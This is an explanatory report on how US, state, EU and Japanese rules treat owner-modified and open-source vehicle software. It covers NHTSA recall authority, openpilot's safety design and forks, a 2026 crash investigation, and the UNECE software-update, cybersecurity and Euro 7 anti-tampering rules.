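Independently of the make-inoperative rule, NHTSA can order a manufacturer of vehicle equipment to recall a product with a safety defect, even if no standard covers the product. In its enforcement guidance, NHTSA (2016) stated that vehicle equipment includes software and aftermarket updates, and it defined software broadly enough to cover code and data. On that view, a calibration file is vehicle equipment.

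The guidance does not say whether this applies to software that someone gives away. The Safety Act's definition covers a part "manufactured or sold" to replace or improve an original one, and the word "or" suggests that a part can qualify without being sold. Replacement firmware for a brake controller fits that wording fairly well. A volunteer developer could argue that Congress had factories in mind when it wrote "manufactured", and that publishing source code is closer to publishing a workshop manual. The guidance is not binding, so a court could accept either argument.

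The test for a defect is easier to meet for software than for most mechanical parts. For a mechanical part, NHTSA often has to show a "significant number" of failures, which courts have interpreted as more than a trivial number but not necessarily a large share of the total. If engineers know the cause, as they often do with a programming error, the agency considers the product defective even if it has never failed on the road. A defect that makes a driver lose control can count as a safety risk without a forecast of injuries.

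Suppose a volunteer's free brake firmware contains an error that can lock one wheel, and 2,000 people have installed it. The error is a safety defect, so if the volunteer legally counts as a manufacturer, she has to report it to NHTSA, notify owners and offer a free remedy. A carmaker would look up the owners in its records and might send the correction over the air, but the volunteer may have only a download count. She can publish a corrected version and a warning within hours, faster than most recalls, but she can't tell who has seen them.

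Forks make recalls harder because an error may survive in several of them. Each maintainer might count as a separate manufacturer, and some may live abroad or use pseudonyms. If the original author has abandoned the project, NHTSA may find nobody able to carry out a recall. It could still warn the public, but people who weren't paying attention would miss the warning.

The file that disables stability control raises a different problem, because it works as its author intended. The Safety Act's definition of a defect includes defects of design, so NHTSA could argue that the file's design creates an unreasonable risk. But few owners would install a remedy that restores a system they had chosen to switch off.

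Carmakers worry that they will be held responsible instead. According to Vehicle Service Pros' *OEMs, aftermarket suppliers differ on NHTSA guidance* (2017), their trade group feared that its members would have to recall cars if a malicious aftermarket update compromised a safety system. Under NHTSA's guidance, risks from predictable abuse may be safety defects, which gives some basis for this concern. Determann and Perens found that safety rules had not so far pushed carmakers towards either open or closed designs, but warned that carmakers might lock down their products if the law held them responsible for harm from other people's software.

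### What the states add

States regulate how people use and maintain cars, so their laws can apply to the owners whom federal law does not restrict. Besides limiting specific modifications such as window tint and ride height, some states impose a general duty to keep a vehicle safe. Arkansas, for example, has a law on the safe mechanical condition of vehicles. If a prosecutor used such a law against the owner in the stability-control example, the owner could point out that many older cars never had stability control and are legal to drive.

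Periodic safety inspection could catch some changes, but most states do not require it. Vermont Legislative Research Service's *State Motor Vehicle Safety Inspections and Emissions Testing* (2026) counted 17 states with inspections every year or two, including New Hampshire, which was about to stop. The Autopian's *New Hampshire Is Ending Mandatory Vehicle Inspections* counted 14, or 13 without New Hampshire.

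The lower count is more convincing. The Vermont list includes New Jersey, which stopped inspecting private cars for safety in 2010, according to The Autopian. It also includes Ohio because of a rule about emissions inspections, and Utah, which ended safety inspections for most private cars in 2018. Without those three states and New Hampshire, 13 remain.

The status of New Hampshire's inspection programme became unclear. A federal judge blocked the state's repeal of inspections, according to NFIB, a small-business association. But the state's Executive Council refused to extend the contract of the company that ran the programme, and the contract ended on January 31, 2026.

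States are moving towards fewer safety inspections. In *Follow Up Testimony* to Vermont legislators, Collin (2026) reported finding no state that had made its safety inspections of private vehicles stricter. West Virginia moved from annual inspections to one every two years in 2024. Texas abolished safety inspections for non-commercial vehicles on January 1, 2025, although owners still pay a $7.50 "inspection program replacement fee" (Texas Department of Public Safety, *Vehicle Safety Inspection Program Changes Now in Effect*, 2025).

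Even where safety inspections are still required, they are poorly suited to finding altered software. Inspectors typically check the tyres, brakes, lights, windscreen, wipers, mirrors, seat belts, steering and suspension. A car with a disabled stability-control program can pass these checks if its warning light works normally. California compares the engine software reported at Smog Check with approved versions, but it has no routine safety inspection for private cars that could check brake software in the same way.

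Maryland requires a safety inspection when a used car is sold or transferred. If inspectors also compared the brake and steering software with the manufacturer's versions, the buyer would learn of a change before taking on the risk. Inspectors would need a list of official versions from each carmaker and a reliable way to read the control units.

### The bills before Congress in 2026

None of the main vehicle bills that Covington summarised in mid-2026 appears to change the law for owners. The summary lists no provision that would extend the make-inoperative rule to them or ban products that disable safety equipment. The SELF DRIVE Act would create a federal system for automated vehicles and let their developers remove manual controls. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would require NHTSA to review its standards every four years and study how to get more recalled cars repaired. The BUILD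 America 250 Act, which a House committee approved in May, deals with automated commercial vehicles.

The reviews could still affect modifications indirectly, because the make-inoperative rule protects only equipment that a standard requires. Repealing a requirement could therefore free businesses to disable that equipment. NHTSA asked in January 2026 which of its standards no longer served a safety purpose, and in June it issued 14 rules removing text it considered obsolete. Newer requirements had already replaced that text, so the changes should make little difference to workshops.

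### A deliberate liberty or a gap

There is good evidence that Congress meant to exempt owners from the make-inoperative rule. It wrote the rule in 1974 to cover a list of businesses, whereas the Clean Air Act's tampering ban now covers "any person". It did not add owners when it amended the rule in 2015 to cover rental companies. The original rule even let businesses disconnect seat-belt buzzers and the interlocks that kept a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up, so Congress was evidently aware that people resented some safety equipment.

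NHTSA has also treated the exemption as a freedom for owners. When SEMA complained that the stability-control standard would deny consumers the right to accessorise their vehicles, the agency answered that individual owners "are not regulated" under the Safety Act. Its decision to allow an off switch was a practical way to accommodate that freedom. Most drivers who want the system off can press a button, and it turns back on the next time they start the car.

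The exemption for owners made more sense when disabling a safety system took tools and skill. Most owners would have had to ask a mechanic, and the law forbade the mechanic to do it. Owners who did the work themselves changed one car at a time. Now an expert can write a file that disables the system, and thousands of people can load it without knowing anything about brakes or going to a workshop. The law may not prohibit distributing that file, even though it prohibits a mechanic from disabling the system on a single car.

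The law's history favors the view that Congress deliberately left owners free to modify their own vehicles, but it does not show that Congress considered software in 1974, when carmakers had barely begun to put computers in cars. Congress could close most of the gap without regulating owners by banning the supply of products whose main effect is to disable required safety equipment, as the Clean Air Act does for emission controls. Owners could still write and load their own code. The ban would have to be narrow to avoid covering the tools that mechanics use to service brakes and the programs that researchers use to find faults.

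## Driver assistance that owners install themselves

Openpilot is the best-known program that owners install to steer and brake their own cars. It keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic while a human driver supervises. Comma.ai, a San Diego company that the hacker George Hotz founded in 2015, publishes the code and sells a device to run it.

The current device, the comma four, costs $999. comma.ai says installation takes about 15 minutes, according to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The owner removes the trim near the mirror, unplugs the factory camera, connects a harness made for her car model and mounts the device on the windscreen. As a private owner, she needs no federal approval and is exempt from the make-inoperative rule.

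openpilot uses motors and brakes that the car already has, so it works only on cars with suitable factory equipment, such as electric power steering. comma.ai's list of *Supported Cars* contains 332 models. On some, openpilot controls both steering and speed. On others it only steers, and the factory's adaptive cruise control still does the braking. The division matters after a crash, because a car with openpilot installed may have failed to brake on the carmaker's software.

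### From camera images to commands

The device's cameras record the road 20 times a second, according to kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*. At 70 miles per hour, the car travels about 1.6 metres between images. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training, uses the images to predict the path the car should take. A planning program then turns this path into targets for steering and acceleration.

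A control program then compares the targets with the car's actual movement 100 times a second and calculates the commands. The last step converts these commands into the message format used by that car model and sends them over the CAN bus. DESOSA 2020's *From vision to architecture* describes how an earlier version of the software handles a bend in the road. The network detects the curve, the planner includes it in the route, and the controller changes the turning force on the steering wheel.

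comma.ai trains the network on recordings of people driving. By default, openpilot uploads some driving data from customers' cars, though they can turn this off. A network that only copied recordings of good driving would get little practice at correcting its own mistakes, so comma.ai also lets it drive in a simulator built from the recordings. The company's paper *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes two kinds. One redraws recorded images as they would look from a slightly different position. The other uses a second neural network, called a world model, to generate what the cameras would see next.

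Although the engineers did not program particular driving behaviours into the training, the paper reports that the network learned basic driving and that the method was good enough for a driver-assistance product. The paper covers only steering and leaves speed control to future work. Nobody can tell by reading a network trained this way whether it will recognise a parked police car at night, so someone has to test it.

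### How the safety layer limits commands

comma.ai does not rely on the network to keep the car controllable. A separate processor, the panda, sits between openpilot and the car's network and checks the commands before they reach the car. The company's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that the panda keeps a variable named "controls_allowed". When the driver switches on cruise control, the panda starts to let steering and speed commands through. When she cancels cruise control or touches the brake pedal, it blocks them immediately.

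The project's *Safety* document sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to take back control at once, by braking or pressing the cancel button. The car must also not change its path too quickly for her to react. In practice, the steering limit means that a command at full strength takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration is constant, it comes to

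2 × 1 m ÷ (0.9 s)² = 2.5 metres per second squared

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.9 metres of room on each side, so a wrong steering command at full strength would take it to the lane marking in about 0.85 seconds. An alert driver with her hands on the wheel could probably correct that in time, but she might not if her hands were in her lap, and comma.ai advertises the system as hands-free.

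The panda also relies on limits in the car itself. comma.ai tells developers to use only the messages that carmakers designed for driver assistance, because the factory steering unit already limits their effect. Many cars accept much stronger steering commands in a parking mode, and those commands would be dangerous on a motorway.

This design suits open-source software. The limits do not depend on the neural network, so volunteers can change the model, the display or the tuning without touching the code that lets the driver take over. A reviewer can also read and test a small set of fixed rules far more thoroughly than a neural network.

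But the panda can only block commands, so it cannot make openpilot brake. According to the blog post, "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a system with a supervising driver, because the driver is supposed to act instead. If a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 70 miles per hour and the system does nothing, the car will crash unless the driver notices in time. A device that passes every test of its safety layer could still crash in this way.

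comma.ai acknowledges the problem in its *Limitations* document. Many factors can stop the speed control from working as intended, including a vehicle in the same lane that is not moving, or one that appears when the car in front changes lanes. openpilot also limits how hard it brakes. An illustrative calculation shows why this matters at 70 miles per hour, or 31.3 metres per second. It compares moderate braking at 3.5 metres per second squared, a typical maximum for adaptive cruise control, with an emergency stop at 8:

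moderate braking: 31.3² ÷ (2 × 3.5) = 140 m

emergency stop: 31.3² ÷ (2 × 8) = 61 m

The software would have to recognise the obstacle at least 140 metres away to stop the car in time. If it does so later, only the driver or a separate emergency-braking system can prevent the collision.

### When the driver does not respond

The design therefore depends on the driver paying attention. A cabin camera monitors her face, and openpilot gives increasingly urgent warnings if she seems distracted. If she ignores them, openpilot may become unavailable for a while. *Limitations* warns that the monitoring cannot always detect a tired or inattentive driver and may work poorly at night, in bright light or when her face is partly out of view.

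If openpilot controls the car's speed, it can slow the car when the driver falls asleep. If it only steers, it may only be able to sound a warning or stop steering, as 凤凰网 points out. Releasing the steering at motorway speed with the driver asleep is hardly safe, so this is another exception to the principle that doing nothing is always safe.

### The cancelled product of 2016

comma.ai originally planned to sell a finished product. In 2016 it announced the comma one, also for $999. Before it had delivered any, NHTSA ordered the company to explain how customers would install the device, how it worked and what safety measures it included. Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016) reported on October 28 that comma.ai was abandoning the project. Hotz publicly criticised the regulatory process.

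NHTSA had demanded information, and comma.ai itself withdrew the product. SemiWiki, a technology site, asked whether Tesla should expect the same treatment and described the regulator as pulling the plug, which overstates what happened. For a small company, though, having to prove that such a device is safe may have much the same effect as a ban.

About a month later, comma.ai released openpilot's code and its early hardware designs for anyone to use. The company later returned to hardware, selling a general-purpose computer with cameras. During set-up, the owner enters a web address to choose the driving software, which can be comma.ai's version or someone else's.

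A notice that accompanies openpilot describes it as research software of "alpha quality" and states "THIS IS NOT A PRODUCT". It also makes users responsible for obeying local law. Separating the code from the hardware may make it harder to determine who made the component that failed, but the notice does not exempt openpilot from NHTSA's authority. The agency counts software as vehicle equipment, and comma.ai sells hardware whose main appeal is that it runs openpilot.

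### Forks and what comma.ai can enforce

FrogPilot and sunnypilot are two of the better-known forks of openpilot. A fork can change the display, the driving functions, the model or the control logic.

comma.ai's *Safety* document asks developers of forks not to disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and speed commands. A fork that changes the safety code may not use the openpilot name. Its developers must also keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for their own changes and make sure that the software passes them all.

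sunnypilot's developers say that their official versions follow these rules. The fork's list of sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* bans any weakening of driver monitoring. When the driver presses the brake, the software must stop controlling the speed, and it must not start again by itself when she releases the pedal.

Those two rules mention only speed. Some developers treat steering differently, and at least one fork for Hondas pauses the steering while the driver brakes and resumes it afterwards. This may be convenient in traffic, where drivers brake often, but a driver who braked to take full control may find the car steering again a second later.

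Other developers ignore comma.ai's rules. The notice for Apilot, a fork with a Korean-language manual, tells users that comma.ai has listed it as unsafe, probably because of changes to the driver monitoring and convenience options. The notice also says the developer modified the panda's code. It warns that comma.ai will ban the user's device and that users are responsible for any accident, but still explains how to use the software.

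The ban is comma.ai's main sanction, but it is weak because a device shut out of the company's servers can still steer the car. A driver who doesn't care about storing her trips online loses little. The ban may even make accidents harder to investigate, since comma.ai has no record of what the software was doing once the device stops uploading data. The company can stop a fork from using its trademark, but under an open-source licence it can't stop people from changing the code.

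comma.ai could build devices that run only software it has signed, as carmakers do. That would let it refuse dangerous forks and know which version each customer uses. It would also end the freedom that attracted many of its customers and the volunteers who added support for new cars.

### Five crashes and a federal investigation

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26007) of openpilot and the comma three, comma 3X and comma four. It covers an estimated 30,000 devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency's opening document lists five crashes in which cars hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in all, and 11 others were injured, some seriously.

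The deadliest of these crashes happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit a marked police car that officers had stopped in the left lane while they dealt with another crash. The police car was empty and had its warning lights on. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died, according to 凤凰网's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report. The Toyota's device was running FrogPilot, and comma.ai told NHTSA that the device appeared to have been running third-party software.

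In September 2025, a 2020 Honda Accord in Missouri ran into the vehicle ahead at about 82 miles per hour, causing serious injuries. According to police and court documents cited in Honda's report, the driver had set the cruise control to 80 and fallen asleep. In July 2026, a 2021 Toyota Corolla hit a stopped sedan near Mona, Utah, at about 56 miles per hour.

Less is public about the other fatal crash. Lambert found only four of the five crash reports in NHTSA's published data. Since the Louisiana crash killed two people, the other fatal crash must have killed one. NHTSA says forks may have been involved in some of the crashes, but public accounts tie only the Louisiana crash to a named fork.

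NHTSA's first review of the data suggested that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles", but the agency has not yet concluded that openpilot has a defect. Lambert reports that the agency has confirmed comma.ai's system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", though a device can be on without controlling the car. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) reported that the system was on or engaged in all five crashes, which goes further than the words Lambert quotes.

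For each crash, investigators still have to find out whether openpilot was steering, and whether it or the factory cruise control was responsible for braking. They also need to identify the exact software the car was running. If FrogPilot's developers had changed only the menus and left comma.ai's model in place, for example, the official version might have hit the police car too. In the Missouri case, investigators also need to know whether the driver monitoring was active, what it detected and what warnings it gave.

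The opening document also quotes comma.ai's advertising, including "hands free driving for the car you already have" and the claim that the system can drive "for hours without intervention". In its fine print, the company requires drivers to stay alert and ready to take over at all times. The contrast could matter legally because risks from predictable misuse can count as safety defects. Some people will predictably stop watching the road if a car drives well for hours without their help.

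Neither comma.ai nor Hotz, who stepped back from running the company in 2022, had answered requests for comment by September 27. A preliminary evaluation can end without action or lead to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. Between October 23 and November 19, NHTSA opened ten further investigations and reviews, none of them about comma.ai.

If the case ended in a recall, comma.ai could correct its official version, but a fork would get the correction only if its developer chose to copy it.

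### The same failure in carmakers' systems

Driver assistance of every kind has long had trouble with stationary vehicles. Transport Canada's *Adaptive cruise control* warns drivers that these systems may not respond to stopped vehicles. Volvo Cars states in its manual that its adaptive cruise control does not brake for slow-moving or stationary vehicles.

NHTSA has investigated large carmakers over similar crashes. Krisher (2021) reported in *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles* that the agency opened a case on Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. Those crashes injured 17 people and killed one, and the case covered 765,000 cars. In June 2022 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis of 830,000 cars, according to Fortune (2022).

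The case led to a recall of more than two million Teslas in December 2023. Tesla sent the fix as an online update but then reported 20 more crashes, and NHTSA asked how and why the company had developed the fix, according to Fortune (2024). So even a manufacturer that can update its whole fleet may not solve the problem with one release.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Ford's BlueCruise after two nighttime crashes killed three people (Michigan Public, 2024). Both crashes involved Mustang Mach-E cars on motorways with the system in use. As in comma.ai's case, investigators planned to examine both the system's driving and the camera that monitors the driver.

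### Why the crash counts cannot rank the systems

It is tempting to divide the crashes by the number of vehicles:

comma.ai: 5 crashes ÷ 30,000 devices = 1 per 6,000

Tesla in 2021: 11 crashes ÷ 765,000 cars = 1 per 70,000

This comparison, which makes openpilot look nearly 12 times as dangerous as Autopilot, is close to meaningless. The Tesla count included only crashes at emergency scenes, while the comma.ai count includes crashes with any stopped or slow vehicle in the lane. The periods also differ. Most importantly, a person who spends $999 on driver assistance probably uses it much more than the average Tesla owner used Autopilot, which gives it more chances to crash.

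Miles driven with the system engaged would be a better basis. On its website, comma.ai claims more than 400 million miles in total. If openpilot was in control for half of them, the three deaths would come to 1.5 per 100 million miles, slightly more than the US average of about 1.2 for all driving. This comparison doesn't settle the question either, because two fatal crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate of fatal crashes could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the observed rate to three and a half times as high. The US average also covers all roads, whereas people use driver assistance mostly on motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile.

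The count of crashes may also be incomplete. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires the companies it names to report crashes that involve driver assistance, but a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of one of the fatal BlueCruise crashes from a social media post two weeks later and of the other from federal investigators after a month, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. comma.ai is likely to miss crashes too, especially those involving devices it has banned from its servers. NHTSA found the five crashes partly through a consumer complaint and by contacting police.

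Counts for different kinds of failure are even harder to compare. In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's more advanced system, FSD, citing 58 incidents among an estimated 2.88 million cars. Those incidents involved cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, so the count is of little use for judging how FSD handles stopped vehicles.

### Independent tests

Tests on a closed track avoid these problems because every system faces the same obstacle at the same speed. Few outsiders have published tests of openpilot. In 2020, the American organisation Consumer Reports rated the comma two highly among driver-assistance systems, according to 凤凰网's October analysis. Academic researchers tested a comma device for several months, rebuilt part of its software and concluded in 2022 that it worked in many simple driving situations.

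Both results are evidence that openpilot is good at ordinary driving. But comma.ai has since replaced both the hardware and the driving model, and neither result shows how the current system handles a stationary police car. comma.ai says it tests each release in simulation, on hardware and in cars. Published results from a series of test runs towards stationary targets, in daylight and at night, would be more useful to NHTSA and to buyers than another hundred million miles of normal motorway driving.

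### Consent and equal treatment

The investigation revived an old argument about who should bear the risk of such software. An owner who installs openpilot accepts the risk for herself, but the people in the car that the Corolla hit in Utah, and everyone else on that road, had no say in it. On this view, strangers should not have to share the road with cars running code that amateurs wrote and no authority approved.

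Other road users' lack of consent is a serious objection, but it would also count against Autopilot and BlueCruise, which reached American roads without advance approval, and against sleepy drivers who cause crashes with no driver assistance. "Amateur" is a poor description of comma.ai, which has dozens of employees and its own factory, though it fits many of the forks.

Accountability is a better reason to treat the cases differently. A carmaker knows which software its cars run, can correct it in all of them, and usually has the money to compensate victims. comma.ai can do some of this for customers who run its official version. The maintainer of a fork may have no list of users and no insurance.

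Defenders of openpilot argue that regulators should judge a supervised system by its performance, whoever made it. They can point out that anyone can read openpilot's safety rules, repeat its tests and see what changed between versions, whereas NHTSA had to write to Tesla to find out how it had designed its recall. This openness helps in checking whether the brake pedal cancels the steering, but is less useful for predicting whether the neural network will detect a stopped car. For that, regulators need the same track tests and crash data as they would for a closed system.

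Supervision is the weaker part of the defence for both openpilot and carmakers. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that people stop paying attention when automation works well, and that expecting them to react instantly to a rare mistake is asking them to be superhuman. If that is right, a better driving model can make the problem worse, because the driver sees fewer mistakes and trusts the car more. Telling drivers to stay alert would then not be enough, and makers would have to show that their monitoring keeps drivers attentive.

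An equal test would therefore be demanding, measuring whether the system brakes for stopped vehicles, whether it notices a sleeping driver and how it responds. Some carmakers' systems might fail. comma.ai could submit its official version, but the result would not cover a fork that had replaced the driving model or relaxed the monitoring, even if the fork kept the panda's safety code unchanged.

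## Approval of software changes in Europe and Japan

Europe and Japan use a system called type approval, in which an authority must approve a car model before it goes on sale. The approval covers one design, and every car the factory builds must match it. Manufacturers now change the code in cars they sold years ago, so authorities need a way to tell whether a car on the road still matches the design they approved.

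Two regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) set the main rules in the countries that adopt them, including the EU countries, Britain and Japan. Regulation 156 covers software updates and Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from Britain's approval authority (VCA), the EU has applied Regulation 155 to new car models since July 2022 and to existing ones since July 2024. The page also states that the EU began applying Regulation 156 in July 2022 to new models whose makers update approved features after registration.

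### Regulation 156 and the software identifier

UN Regulation 156 (UN, 2021) mostly regulates how a manufacturer manages its code. The manufacturer must have a software update management system, a set of procedures for assessing, recording and delivering changes. An authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Experts from RDW, the Dutch approval authority, then carry out or check tests before the manufacturer applies for approval of the model (RDW, *Software updates*). Models that are already approved stay approved if the certificate later expires.

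The regulation defines an update as a package that moves software to a new version, including by changing its configuration parameters. A package that only corrects a table of numbers therefore counts as an update.

The RXSWIN (RX Software Identification Number) links the software to the approval. The X stands for the number of the UN regulation that governs the function, and the rest identifies the software version. In an example from UL, a testing company, the identifier for steering software would begin with RX79 because Regulation 79 covers steering. For each identifier, the manufacturer keeps a register of all the relevant programs, with their versions and checksums or similar data. The identifier must be readable through the diagnostic port. A manufacturer that does not store identifiers in the car must declare the software versions to the authority instead, and the car must report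 those versions.

### A braking update, step by step

Suppose a carmaker sells an electric hatchback that slows with both its motor and friction brakes. When the battery is full, the motor can't brake as hard and the software is slow to make up the difference, so the car takes 43 metres to stop from 100 kilometres per hour instead of 40. The engineers write new brake firmware to correct this.

The engineers first find out which other systems depend on the brake unit, such as stability control and automatic emergency braking. They also list the cars that need the update and check each one's last known hardware and software. If 1,500 of 40,000 cars received a newer brake unit during repairs, they must confirm that the update works on those too.

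The manufacturer then has to assess whether the update affects an approved system. It must consider whether the update changes any value used to approve the brakes, whether the approval documents still describe the car, and whether the old test results still cover it. UN Regulation 13-H, the braking rule for cars, sets this limit for its basic stopping test, where v is the speed in kilometres per hour:

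maximum distance = 0.1 × v + 0.006 × v² = 10 + 60 = 70 m

The hatchback meets the limit with either version, but that is not enough. The authority approved a particular split of braking between the motor and the friction brakes, and the new firmware changes that split.

The manufacturer therefore takes the change to the authority that approved the brakes. Under the usual UN procedure, the authority can decide that the existing approval still covers the car or ask for a further test report. If the change leads to an extended or new approval, the manufacturer must change the identifier, for example from RX13H-0417 to RX13H-0418. An update that only reorganised the unit's memory would probably need no new approval, but the manufacturer would still have to record its purpose and its effect on approved systems.

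This arrangement relies heavily on the manufacturer, which first decides whether to involve the authority. The authority can inspect the records later, but a manufacturer that wanted to hide a change could describe it as harmless. That risk is worth taking seriously because Volkswagen hid from regulators that software in its diesel cars cheated on emissions tests.

Finally, the manufacturer sends out the update, which it must protect against forgery. If the update goes over the air, the car must have enough power to finish the installation and must be able to return to the old version or a safe state if the installation fails. Installing a brake update while the car is moving could be dangerous, so the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the car during installation. The owner must be able to find out beforehand what the update changes and how long installation will take, but the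 regulation does not require the owner's consent.

### An owner who writes the same correction

An owner who wrote the same brake firmware could not put it through this process, because only the vehicle manufacturer or its accredited representative may apply for the certificate or the approval. The regulation counts owners, along with drivers, fleet staff and technicians, as "vehicle users" to be informed about updates. It does not forbid owners to change their cars' software, but leaves that to other laws.

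The identifier might not reveal her change either, because the car would still report RX13H-0417 if she altered the firmware but not the identifier. The identifier is like the calibration name in California's Smog Check, which uses a separate checksum to expose alterations. To detect her change, an inspector would have to calculate a checksum from the car's software and compare it with the one in the manufacturer's register. Manufacturers must be able to give authorities the register's contents for periodic inspections, but Regulation 156 does not require the car to report a checksum.

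UN working groups are still revising the system. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these negotiations, summarises a May 2026 proposal to add software identification to 13 UN regulations, including those on brakes and steering. Manufacturers could then apply for approvals that distinguish new cars from updated older ones. In February, the carmakers' international association, OICA, had doubted that adding the identifier to every regulation was worthwhile, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026).

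Another group is working out how authorities might approve components separately from the car. That could eventually let parts makers seek approval for their parts themselves, but in May the group was still developing the concept.

### Whether Regulation 155 requires locks

The Mustang's chief engineer blamed regulation for the car's locks but named no rule. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is an obvious candidate, because carmakers must satisfy it to sell new models in Europe. It requires a manufacturer to manage cyber risks from a model's development until no cars of that model remain in use. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the car against them, test the protections and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The authority must refuse approval if the protections are inadequate.

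An annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider, and several describe what tuners and hobbyists do:

- A device in the diagnostic port changes the vehicle's parameters.
- Someone replaces the software of a control system.
- Someone without authorization changes the settings for the brakes or airbags.
- Someone adds hardware that intercepts messages between control units, as an openpilot harness does.

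The corresponding protections include access controls, security on external ports, and measures to prevent and detect unauthorized access. The annex also lists "product piracy", the extraction of a manufacturer's proprietary software, which threatens the manufacturer's business more than anyone's safety.

The regulation does not require carmakers to lock owners out of their cars' software. It repeatedly refers to "unauthorized" access without specifying who may authorize it. A manufacturer could verify an owner's identity and provide a key that works only on that owner's car, which would still be a form of access control. The regulation requires "proportionate" protections and leaves in force other laws on vehicle access and on replacement parts, "physical and digital". Manufacturers do not have to provide a special environment for running aftermarket software, but they must secure it if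 they do.

In practice, Regulation 155 gives carmakers good reason to keep owners from modifying vehicle software. Locking everyone out is easier to justify to the approval authority than giving owners software access keys, because a manufacturer that issues keys must show that thieves can't misuse them. If it is wrong, it risks losing approval for the whole model, and the regulation offers no benefit for taking that risk.

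EU law on access to repair information limits the conditions carmakers can place on using a car's diagnostic port. In October 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Fiat Chrysler's Italian company, which had made independent repairers register, pay for a subscription and connect to its server before they could fully use the port. The court held that carmakers could not impose access conditions that EU law did not contain. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026) has since set requirements for secure access to diagnostic information. These rules help repairers restore cars, but they do not give tuners a right to load different software.

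### Anti-tampering duties under Euro 7

The EU's newest emissions law, Euro 7, pushes carmakers harder to lock their vehicles' software. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024) has applied to new models of cars and vans since November 29, 2026, and will apply to nearly all new cars and vans a year later.

Euro 7 defines tampering as disabling or modifying the engine, pollution controls, diagnostics or certain other systems, including their software, so that the vehicle no longer complies with the regulation. A tune that keeps the car compliant is therefore not tampering. But manufacturers must minimise weaknesses that may lead to tampering and, "to the fullest extent possible", prevent people from exploiting them. If someone finds a weakness later, the manufacturer must take all possible measures to remove it, such as a software update.

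If a tuning company finds a way to load its calibrations into a 2027 car, the carmaker has to block the method, even if every calibration the company sells is clean. Someone else could use the same method to switch off the particulate filter. Once it is blocked, the clean calibrations will no longer load either. The carmaker can't let owners switch off the anti-tampering measures, because these must stay active for as long as the car is in use. NCC Group, a security consultancy, writes that certificates under Regulations 155 and 156 are becoming evidence that the measures work.

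The regulation gives makers of replacement parts some protection. A carmaker may not cite tampering as a reason to deny them the information and tools needed to make a compatible part work, unless it can show that doing so is proportionate. The part must meet the carmaker's technical requirements. This protection helps a company whose replacement sensor has to communicate with the engine's control unit. It applies less readily to a performance tune, because the purpose of a tune is to depart from the carmaker's settings.

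Euro 7 also gives companies other than the carmaker a narrow route to approval. An authority can approve a replacement pollution control system separately from the car, and the definition of such a system includes its control units and software. A company could therefore seek approval for a replacement catalyst system with its own controller, but not for a tune sold by itself, which does not fit the definition.

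The ban on tampering applies to "economic operators and independent operators", broadly the companies that make, import and sell vehicles and the independent businesses that help repair them. It does not mention private owners. This makes it more like the US make-inoperative rule than the Clean Air Act, which covers "any person". Whether an owner may drive the altered car depends mainly on national law.

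### What a German owner has to do

A German owner who wants to tune her car should first look for a tune approved for her model and engine, which a workshop can then load. If the approval requires an inspection, as it can for physical parts, she must promptly have an inspector confirm the installation. If the car's recorded power changes, she also needs to have the registration document corrected. She should tell her insurer too, since a more powerful car may be a greater risk.

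If the tune has no approval, the owner can ask an official expert to assess the modified car, as she could after an unapproved physical change. For an engine tune, the expert will probably want an emissions test and perhaps proof that the brakes can handle the extra power.

If she does neither, the car may lose its operating permit. A large increase in power could count as a danger to other people even if the exhaust stays clean. Whichever route she takes, she must also comply with Germany's 2024 rule on software changes.

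An approval or assessment covers only the software that somebody examined. If the owner later downloads an improved version or changes a fuel value, she can't rely on the old paperwork to show that the car is still legal. Owners in Germany can legalise their own code, but the process is practical mainly for those who don't plan to change it again.

### The new EU inspection rules

German inspectors have plugged an adapter into the diagnostic port since 2015 to help check a car's electronic systems, but EU countries differ in how closely they examine electronics. In April 2025, the European Commission proposed that inspection stations across the EU check more electronic safety systems and measure nitrogen oxides and fine particles, partly to find cars with altered emission controls. It also proposed yearly inspections for cars and vans more than ten years old. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's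 research service, explained that existing inspections missed unsafe vehicles and did not detect enough air pollution.

The Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness package* (2026) announced that negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments had reached a provisional deal on December 2, 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (2026), inspections will cover automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and other driver-assistance systems, as well as the components of electric and hybrid vehicles. Cars and vans more than four years old will still need an inspection only every two years, although countries may require more frequent ones. Authorities will also be able to order a safety assessment after a major accident.

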